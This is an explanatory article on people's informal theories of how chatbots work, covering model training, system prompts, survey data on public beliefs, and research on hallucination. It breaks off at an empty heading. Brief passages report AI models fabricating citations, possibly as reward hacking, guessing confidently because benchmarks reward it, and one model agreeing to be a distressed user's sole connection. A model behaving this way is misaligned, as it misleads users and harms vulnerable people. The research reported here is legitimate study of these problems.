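# Lay theories of why chatbots behave as they do, and how accurate they are

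## What decides how a chatbot behaves?

A chatbot is a software product that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Each is built around a language model, a very large neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The company adds standing instructions, stored notes about the user, web search and other tools, filters, and the window in which the conversation appears.

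Users see almost none of what decides how a chatbot behaves, but they still form explanations for it. Some believe it looks up its answers. Others believe that the company built it to keep them talking, that it mirrors whoever is typing, that it remembers everything, or that the company tells it what to say. Researchers call these lay theories, or folk theories. Several are wrong about the language model but partly right about the product around it, so assessing them fairly has to start with what each part does.

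### Lay theories and mental models

Researchers define lay theories in different ways. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), the outline of a conference panel on how people understand social media feeds, compares four definitions, all of which concern informal knowledge. The anthropological definition requires causal explanations that people use to interpret the world and intervene in it, while the cognitive science definition requires only that the understanding did not come straight from formal teaching. The choice of definition affects which beliefs count as theories. Some users in earlier studies could describe a feed's algorithm only as a mysterious outside influence, which meets the looser cognitive science definition but hardly meets the anthropological one.

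A workable definition of a lay theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses nearly the same wording and adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, regardless of who gives it. Engineers and policymakers hold folk theories too. Several popular folk theories began as analogies or arguments with a limited point. In 2023, for instance, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web to make a point about compression, but people started repeating the analogy as a full account.

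A mental model is a person's working picture of a system's parts and of how information moves between them. Norman's 1983 chapter on how people use everyday devices, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguishes this picture from the "conceptual model" that designers and teachers draw up to be accurate and complete. Norman watched people work through arithmetic problems on three types of pocket calculator. One type had to be cleared before each new problem, and emptying every register took two presses of its CLEAR button. The other two needed no clearing. People pressed CLEAR several times on all three. They were wrong about how two of the calculators worked, but the extra presses did no harm and let them use one rule for every device. Norman concluded that mental models must be functional but need not be accurate. A false belief about a chatbot may or may not be just as harmless.

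Researchers often study people's mental models by asking for a drawing. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people start booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Gemini, stopped them just before the booking went through, and asked them to sketch where their data had travelled. Some participants pictured the chatbot as a representation of its parent company. The researchers think these mental models deserve study because they guide what people do, including what they are willing to type.

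### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the transport museum is open on Monday.

The language model always receives the user's question as part of a longer text, which the product's software assembles. The text begins with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions, which often include today's date. If the product has a memory feature, the software may insert a stored note, for instance that the user lives in Glasgow. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, and then the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who helped build the open model Tülu 3, describes the format. Each part carries a label for its role (system, user or assistant), and the text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Everything must fit inside the context window, the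 amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). After "The museum is", "closed" might get 70 percent and "open" 20. A separate rule then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common in these random draws. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker.

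The model's first output may be a request for a web search instead of an answer, written in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search, adds the results, such as a museum's opening hours, to the context window and calls the model again. Adding outside documents to the context window is called retrieval, and it can also happen before the first call. Many current models also generate reasoning text before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long on a hard problem.

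Filters may act on the question or on the finished answer. Lin recounts that in the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

Two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because the chatbot has saved different notes about them, its web search returned different pages, or it randomly selected different words. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence for any theory of how a chatbot works.

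### How developers make the model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the network predict each next token in a very large collection of text. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, an unfinished sentence asking who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law, and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a version of such a model after further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and then stopped.

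The whole difference between those two outputs comes from post-training. This usually starts with developers showing the model many questions with good replies. They use the same next-token training as before, but score only the model's predictions of the reply. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the manner of an assistant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works on whole answers instead of single tokens. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. The chatbot's model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The score is a stand-in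 for what people want, and a model pushed too hard towards it can become worse by other standards. Much of RLHF's effect is on the manner of a model's replies. If a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a model might say that they will be fine and should stop overthinking, or it might acknowledge the stress and suggest one quick practice run. RLHF is largely what moves a model towards the second kind of reply.

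The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with a program where possible. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, the program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in January 2025. Its reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown quickly since.

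These changes have made some common explanations out of date. For example, "It was trained to say what people like" described most of the training process in 2022 but describes one part of it now. That year, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages centred on human preferences, and the first ChatGPT's training followed the same approach. For some 2026 models, developers first train a set of specialists separately, each in its own field, then combine their skills into one model in a final stage. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

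### Four places a behaviour can come from

When a chatbot does something odd, the cause may be the training data, post-training, the company's instructions, or the conversation itself, including stored notes and retrieved pages. These four causes can look alike from the outside.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in stray metaphors. The company's figures point to the "Nerdy" personality, an option ChatGPT offered at the time and switched on through a system prompt, rather than to the obvious guess that the model had picked up an internet fashion from its training data. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all uses of "goblin", nearly eighty times the rate per response found elsewhere.

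The prompt asked for playfulness, which explained part of the habit. The rest came from training. OpenAI had taught the personality with a reward signal that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same task without them. As training went on, mentions of goblins also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI found many examples among the model-written answers it had reused as training material. It retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to leave the creatures out.

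OpenAI investigated itself, using data that nobody outside the company can examine, and it presents the spread as the most likely explanation of its evidence. Still, it is hard to see how any user could have worked this out. A person who came across a goblin in a chatbot's reply in spring 2026 was seeing a side effect of a reward for a personality they might never have selected.

A long conversation can also change how a chatbot behaves, even when its weights stay the same. Lambert describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which Llama 3.3 70B exchanged messages with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, the model's internal activity moved away from the pattern typical of its assistant role, and by the sixteenth turn it was agreeing to be the user's only connection. When the researchers held that activity within its usual range, the reply warned against isolation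 instead. Because the user was simulated and the model ran without a commercial product's filters, the experiment does not show how often this happens to real people.

### Lin's minimal model

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, summarized these mechanisms in a "minimal working model" and added four distinctions. According to Lin, most popular errors about chatbots arise when people observe something true but overlook one of these distinctions.

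Take the slogan that a chatbot is just autocomplete. It is true of the training objective, since pretraining does reward the prediction of the next token. It says little about the deployed system, which may have search, a calculator or a database attached. On a test of current facts, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 to 49.0 percent when software put search results in its prompt, with the same model underneath. (Lin's other example is weaker. A genomics tool built on a language model scored 0.83 where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, but that comparison runs across different models, and some of the gap may be theirs.)

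Another slogan, that chatbots produce the average of the internet, overlooks the difference between the learned distribution, meaning all the continuations to which the model gives some probability, and the particular sample a user sees. Bland prose usually results from product choices such as a low temperature and a cautious system prompt. Still, the sameness people complain about is real. Lin cites a study in which stories written with AI help were individually more creative but also more like one another.

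Chatbots can have three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the model's weights retain of the training data, in compressed and incomplete form. Contextual memory is whatever is currently in the context window. External memory is what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, profiles and past chats, and may insert into the context window later. A user who says "it remembers me" may be right because the product has stored a profile, but the weights don't change while people use the chatbot. How long companies keep stored material varies by product.

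The last distinction is between competence and agency. A system may perform a task well and use information appropriately without showing that it has beliefs, wishes or intentions. Lin thinks some people wrongly infer a mind from fluent text, while others wrongly infer from the lack of a mind that the competence must be fake.

### What is settled and what is disputed

Most of this is established engineering. Models output probabilities over tokens, a separate rule picks among them, post-training changes the same weights as pretraining, and product memory sits outside the model. Anyone with the skill can confirm the main points on a model whose weights are public. Independent groups retrained or edited DeepSeek-R1 and cut its political refusals while keeping most of its ability, so part of the censorship was in the weights. Another part was in the app's filters. Outsiders cannot confidently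 tell which restrictions come from the weights and which from filters in closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Specialists disagree about how much post-training adds. A 2023 paper on a model called LIMA proposed that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a format. Lambert says this is wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises scores across a range of reasoning tests. He previously thought that post-training draws out ability already latent in the model, but now thinks this probably holds only for lighter training recipes.

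Lin's fourth distinction goes beyond engineering. Lin states flatly that these systems have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness, citing an earlier paper by Lin. In the article's conclusion, however, Lin says the framework does not settle whether language models understand, reason or have agency. These statements conflict as written, because denying that a system has intentions takes a side on whether it has agency.

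Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, report an argument that chatbots cannot lie, because a text-predicting engine has no experiences or intentions and so cannot misrepresent the world as it sees it. On this argument, even calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" is misleading, because the word suggests that the system perceives something. But the argument assumes what is in question. The fact that a system produces text one token at a time does not by itself determine whether the whole system has anything that should be called intention, and philosophers disagree about what would. A safer conclusion is that fluent first-person text is poor evidence of a mind. The lay theory that a chatbot means what it says is harder to judge than the theory that it stores every chat in its weights, which is false.

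### Which product, and on what date

Even the settled facts hold only for particular products. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that the company updates the system prompt for Claude's website and mobile apps from time to time, and that these updates do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. The same model can therefore behave differently in Anthropic's app and in a bank's customer-service chat.

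A system prompt can also change from one day to the next. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks the published versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got its first prompt on 15 October 2025 and a revised one on 18 January 2026, with no new model in between. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two later Claude models, Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics and a request for brief answers. An automated summary of the same revision also lists deletions, including rules against inviting users to continue the conversation. Deleting those rules is only weak evidence that Claude tries to keep people talking, because a company can delete an instruction when training has made it unnecessary. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an Anthropic employee who said the company made the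 cut, in its programming tool, because the new models work better with fewer instructions. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, also treats prompts as having to keep up with changing models and products.

The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for two of its products, Claude Code and Cowork. The published prompt also no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the chatbot produced detailed rules for it and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that the app adds for particular features. That would fit how these products work, but the only evidence for the extra blocks was the chatbot's own description of its context.

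## How do people think chatbots work?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI and included several quiz questions on how chatbots work. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. The institute's analysis covered attitudes, but it released the full dataset, and the education researcher Punya Mishra examined the quiz answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

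Most people (86 percent) said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, rather than play video games, control robots or manage spreadsheets. Far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot responds to a question. Only 28 percent picked the intended answer, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The most popular answer, at 45 percent, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 percent chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each answer.

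People did somewhat better on how chatbots learn to write. 39 percent correctly said the AI read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles, 33 percent said programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23 percent said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents tended to choose the programmers' rules, while Gen Z respondents were the most likely to answer correctly.

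In the same quiz, 51 percent of respondents knew that "hallucination" means making things up. 21 percent took the word literally and said that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant a system overwhelmed by too many questions. The question tests whether people know the term, and someone who has never heard it may still have caught a chatbot in an error. Mishra therefore goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

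Regular users did no better than everyone else on the question about how chatbots produce answers, with 27 percent answering correctly and 44 percent choosing the database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means (49 percent versus 52). These gaps are too small to mean much, since about 30 percent of the sample, or roughly 700 people, used chatbots at least sometimes, and a group that size has a margin of error near six points. A large advantage for users would have shown up, but none did. Frequent users did do better on the question about learning, so whatever they know about training doesn't seem to carry over to how chatbots produce answers.

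### When people can say "not sure"

The share who chose the right answer, 28 percent, is within the margin of error of the 25 percent expected from blind guessing among four options. Respondents can't all have been guessing blindly, because only 6 percent chose the human writer. But the four shares add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "I don't know". Those who had never thought about the question had to choose whatever sounded most plausible, such as a computer looking something up in a database.

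The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had asked 5,101 US adults a similar question two years earlier, in May 2023, and told them to select "Not sure" if they didn't know an answer. More than half did so on this question, according to Sidoti and Vogels (2023) in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*.

| How a chatbot produces its answer | Sidoti and Vogels: Pew, May 2023 | Mishra: Searchlight, August 2025 |
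|---|---|---|
| From word patterns it has learned | 32% | 28% |
| By searching the internet (Pew) or a database (Searchlight) | 9% | 45% |
| From prewritten responses | 4% | 21% |
| By randomly reusing the question's keywords (Pew) or through a human writer (Searchlight) | 3% | 6% |
| Not sure | 53% | – |

Two thirds of the people who gave a definite answer in 2023 were right, which gives a very different impression of the public than saying that nearly three quarters are wrong.

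Forced choice probably explains a good part of the difference, but not all of it. Removing "Not sure" can only raise the share of correct answers, because some unsure respondents will guess correctly. If Pew's unsure respondents had split evenly among the four options, about 45 percent of all respondents would have been right and 22 percent would have chosen search, but Searchlight found nearly the reverse.

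Wording may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew's correct answer mentioned text pulled from the internet, which could attract anyone who vaguely associates ChatGPT with the web. Searchlight's correct answer described the chatbot as "guessing", which may have seemed wrong to people because chatbots are often right. People may also have changed their minds between 2023 and 2025, as chatbots with web search became common. To separate these causes, pollsters would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question and offer "Not sure" to only one half. Until someone does, the fairest reading is that lookup is the most common answer when people have to choose one, and that many of them are only guessing.

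Knowledge also varied widely by education and age. In Pew's survey, 49 percent of college graduates chose the correct answer, compared with 17 percent of people with a high school education or less. The figure was 45 percent among adults under 30 and 15 percent among those 65 and older.

Both surveys are ageing. Guskin and Schreier (2026), summarizing a later Pew report for ABC News in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, write that 49 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. The new users may have new theories of how chatbots work, but recent polls offer little evidence on this. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and 3 percent search engines, but these answers don't show how people think chatbots work.

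British survey evidence has a similar gap. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about their use of chatbots, their trust in them and how human-like the conversations felt, but did not ask how they thought chatbots work. Answers from this online sample would probably have overstated the public's understanding, since 93 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent of people in Britain according to a 2026 Ipsos study the paper cites.

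Pollsters can avoid suggesting a theory by letting people answer in their own words, but many of the answers are then hard to count. *Transcript Functioning* lists German replies about how the program works. One person wrote that it searches the internet, another that it takes information from the database, and a third that it determines which words probably have to follow. Others gave no theory of how it works, writing that it answers any question you have, that it is "like a chat", or that they hadn't looked into it yet.

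### Interviews and drawings

Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used ChatGPT or a similar product in 2023 for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), and had them draw what happens to their messages. The researchers sorted the participants' drawings and explanations into three ways they thought a chatbot produces an answer.

Four participants described something close to magic and had little to say about how a message leads to an answer. Eight pictured a "super searcher". One of them described ChatGPT breaking her message into keywords, searching its database for them and trying to combine the results. Others in this group thought hand-written rules matched keywords to stored material, or human staff helped with the replies. Six pictured a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a well-known critique of language models. They understood that a single trained model produces words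 one after another, partly at random, based on the user's message and the words it has already produced.

Nine of the 19 participants had technical backgrounds, including all six of these. Of the other three, two gave the magic account and one was a searcher. Some technical knowledge evidently helps but is not enough.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what the company does with users' messages afterwards. Eight people thought the company uses their input as a quality indicator, to tell whether an answer was satisfactory, and that the system then favours answers like the successful ones. Ten thought that their messages become training data and can influence later answers, and two of them believed that the training produced a personal model for them alone. People who agreed on how the chatbot produces answers could still disagree on how their data is used. The eight searchers, for example, split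 evenly between the two views of user input.

These interviews are now dated. Ten of the participants used only GPT-3.5, an early model that could not search the web in ChatGPT, so the super searcher picture described their chatbot less accurately than it would describe most current ones. The interviews also can't show how common each picture is, because 19 volunteers can't represent the public, even though their 42 percent (eight out of 19) is close to Searchlight's 45. One person who had qualified for the study withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data, and the researchers suspect that others with similar concerns stayed away.

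Other small studies have also found that people think chatbots search for their answers. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) reports that several interviewees described ChatGPT as a tool for data mining or scraping, whether they rated their own knowledge high or low. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health were widely unsure how the answers were produced, and often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. Different researchers found this belief in different groups over three years, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample or questionnaire.

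The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the US and India who use chatbots at least once a week and follow the news. Participants shared their screens and talked through what they were doing as they showed how they use a chatbot, which let the interviewer see their theories in use.

According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does, so they described it in human terms, saying it "thinks", "reads" and "knows". Sometimes this was plainly shorthand. At other times people seemed to reason from it, supposing that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to and that its answer must therefore match them. Most saw no need to open the links, and one American explained that double-checking was unnecessary because it was always possible.

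People also often compared chatbots to a library. An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored, and others thought that chatbots collect their material from sources such as Google and YouTube. Some concluded that a system which draws on so many sources and has no opinion of its own must be neutral. One American treated an answer as a mix of sources in measurable proportions that the user could change, and wanted to know what percentage came from Fox News and what percentage from CNN in order to ask for an even split next time.

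The interviewees also disagreed. At least one called chatbots a black box and worried that they might covertly promote products. Well over half had received inaccurate information from chatbots, which fits the suspicion that the hallucination question in the Searchlight survey underestimates how many people know that chatbots get things wrong. CNTI warns that interviews like these can't show how common a behaviour is. It says it has avoided quantitative terms, but its text often uses "most" and "many", which are safer to read as describing only the interviewees.

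### Where the theories come from

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople arrive at their explanations of chatbots. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from what the chatbot did when they tried it, and compared it with familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what it is like, and what users can expect from it, and these theories shaped how participants used chatbots.

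Technical terms can mislead people because so many of them are metaphors. "Machine learning" can suggest a machine that learns from each conversation, which is not what engineers mean by it. The one in five Americans who thought that a hallucinating AI sees images in its mind were, reasonably, taking "hallucinating" in its ordinary sense. Experts are partly to blame. Lin cites research showing that computer scientists have used more and more human-like language in their papers, and that news coverage then amplifies it.

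Learning from use has a different weakness, because a chatbot's behaviour usually fits several explanations. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), participants used both a web search and an AI chat, and several suspected that the chat's answers were somehow connected to their earlier search results. This was a reasonable guess with both tools in front of them, but in most cases it was wrong or only partly right. One participant in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better over the course of a conversation, and concluded that the model was adapting itself to her. But the answers could improve without such adaptation, since by the tenth message the model has far more of the conversation to go on.

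Chance can also make a theory look right. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) is a study of people using Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, to help them analyse data. When an answer disappointed them, participants formed a hypothesis about what had gone wrong and reworded the request. Often the next answer was better. But a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the old wording might also have produced a better answer on a second try. To find out, a user would have to run both versions several times and compare the results, which is a lot of work for a single chart. So the user keeps the theory and adopts a new rule for writing prompts. The rule may be harmless, like the extra CLEAR presses of Norman's calculator users.

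People most readily compare chatbots to other people. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want "theory of mind", and some now use "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, argues that conversation makes it easy for people to draw on their theory of mind when forming a theory of machine. They ask questions, get replies and adjust their expectations, as they would with a stranger, and a few natural-sounding replies can be enough to start the process.

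The article's main evidence is an experiment in which people estimated quantities using advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. Some saw only a recommended number, while others also got a verbal explanation or could ask for one. Both the explanations and the chance to ask for them led people to give the advice more weight, but they gave it less weight when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. So people respond to a chatbot's explanations of its reasoning. But the experiment measured how far they followed the advice, so any conclusion about what they came to believe about the chatbot is an inference.

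According to In-Mind, treating a chatbot as a person is a way to cope with an opaque system, and it often works well. But it hides the differences between chatbots. For example, someone who has formed a view of "what AI is like" from a chatbot with web search may apply it to one without.

### One person, several theories

People often have more than one explanation for a chatbot's behaviour, which a multiple-choice question that allows only one answer can't capture. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) looks at how users explain manipulative behaviour by chatbots. Its participants gave what the study calls hybrid accounts, explaining the chatbot's behaviour with human-like reasoning while recognising that it was a statistical system. The explanation they relied on affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

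People who think chatbots search for answers often hold mixed theories too. The people in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* who called ChatGPT a scraping tool also spoke of predictive algorithms. In the Searchlight survey, they could honestly have ticked both the database and the next-word answer, and their choice might have depended on what they had last used a chatbot for. This makes the 45 percent who chose the database and the 28 percent who chose next-word prediction look less like two separate groups, one wrong and one right.

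Interviews leave room for mixed accounts, but they can also lead people to form a theory they didn't have before. One of Zhang's participants drew her picture of ChatGPT, explained it, and then said that it was a black box to her and that she had never thought about it before. Her drawing is good evidence of what she could come up with when a researcher asked her to draw, but it doesn't show whether she had ever acted on that idea. CNTI's screen-sharing sessions are better in this respect, because what people did with a chatbot's links shows something about their beliefs even when they couldn't put them into words.

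These quiz questions also cover only mechanism, such as how a chatbot picks its words. They can't detect lay theories about motive, like the one many Reddit users hold about why chatbots flatter them.

### What counts as the right answer

Quiz results also depend on which answers are counted as correct. In the Searchlight survey, the correct answer was that a chatbot guesses the next words from learned patterns. But Lin's list of six misconceptions begins with the idea that a language model is "just" a next-word predictor. The same belief can therefore be treated as correct or as a misconception, depending on whether the person thinks it fully explains how a chatbot works.

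Someone whose chatbot has just shown a "searching the web" message and five links has good reason to say that it looked something up. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* notes that chatbots do retrieve information when they have a search tool. The answer Pew counted as wrong in 2023, that ChatGPT searches the internet and summarizes the top results, now roughly describes some of what it does. Searchlight's stricter wording, that a chatbot looks up "the exact answer" in a database, doesn't fit even a chatbot with search, which still has to compose its reply.

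The training question has a similar problem. The 23 percent who said people typed in answers to millions of questions were wrong about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but people did write some of the example replies that developers use in post-training. The 39 percent who chose reading huge amounts of text described pretraining but left out post-training.

Even careful quizzes about how language models work can word their answers imprecisely. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants learned how language models work and then took a short test. One question offered four ways a model might generate text: repeatedly predicting the next most likely word, copying text it has seen, using search engines, or following strict rules. Another asked how a model typically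 selects the next word, and distinguished always taking the most probable one from picking among several probable ones. A participant who fully understood the second question could reasonably object to the phrase "most likely word" in the first.

Researchers and institutions can also be too sure of the official answer. CNTI corrects its interviewees' talk of thinking by stating that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not reasoning. That is a confident claim, because chatbots often write out pages of intermediate steps before they reply, and specialists disagree about how to interpret those steps. Lin finds similar mistakes in the AI policies of academic publishers. As of April 2026, for instance, the publisher SAGE warned that some models have no information from after a certain year. This is true of what a model retains from training, but some products can also search for newer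 material.

A fairer survey would name a product and describe a situation. It could ask what ChatGPT does when it answers with links and when it answers without them, let people choose several answers, and include "Not sure". Some of the 45 percent were probably describing web search, but others would still believe that the exact answer is stored in a database.

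## Does a chatbot look its answers up?

A chatbot sometimes looks its answers up, but often the answer comes from the language model alone, and the two kinds of reply can look much the same. Suppose someone asks for the title of a scientist's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot may search the web and summarise what it finds, and only then is it looking something up in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, the model may reproduce a title it memorised word for word in training, or compute a likely title from its weights.

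### An answer from the weights

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, as they report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning to play games, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

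A language model's weights make phrases like "online algorithms" probable after a computer scientist's name and the word "dissertation", but they don't contain a list of people and their dissertations. The lookup theory is right that the information originally came from documents, and a correct answer from the weights can be as exact as a stored one. However, the theory misleads people about what happens when the information is missing, because a language model can still produce a title where a database would return nothing.

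### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two causes, one in pretraining and one in the way developers test their models.

The pretraining argument starts from a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

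error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. The last two terms are usually small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. So if a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also generate false ones. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't.

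For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once estimates how much the text leaves out altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The argument holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

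Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and it does reduce some kinds of error. But most tests give no credit for that answer, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. Those nine mark answers as either right or wrong, so a model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. If the tests deducted three points for each wrong answer, the same guess would score −1.8 on average.

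*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would have a reason not to use the method. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself.

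The mathematical proof covers only pretraining, and the claim about tests is an argument about incentives. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, and AI companies can train their own models with rewards for declining to answer, whatever the public benchmarks measure.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for the effect of such incentives in 12 openly available models at different stages of training. The models answered 900 questions, some of which had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it, and asking for citations raised it sharply only in the post-trained models. Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. Post-trained models may simply be better at following an instruction to supply citations, whether or not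 they have any. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", since nobody varied the reward during training to test its effect.

Other researchers emphasise different causes of hallucination. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program could answer some questions from a fixed set of stored answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be right if "I don't know" doesn't count as an error.

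A database fails differently from a language model. If an entry is missing, it returns no result, and if an entry is wrong, it returns the same wrong answer until someone corrects it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A precise date from a language model, unlike one from a database, isn't good evidence that somebody recorded it. Asking again in a new chat is an easy check. Different answers are a warning, but matching answers prove little, because a model can repeat a common error.

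### A memorised passage

Models rarely get the title of Albert Einstein's dissertation wrong, because it appears in so many documents. Each repetition in training makes the same next word more probable, until the model reproduces the whole title. Lin notes that models can also reproduce longer texts, such as boilerplate and famous passages, which raises privacy and copyright concerns.

Reciting memorized text is the closest a language model comes to lookup without a search tool. But the model has no record of which document the words came from, and randomly choosing one unusual word can lead it away from the original. It can also memorize false statements that are repeated often, so a popular misquotation may come out as reliably as a real quotation.

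Most of what models write is not copied. Lin describes it as a recombination of patterns from many sources, and suggests checking whether an output matches a training text before calling it memorised. Lin also criticises academic publishers whose AI policies warn mainly about copied passages, because uncredited paraphrase is more common.

### An answer from the web

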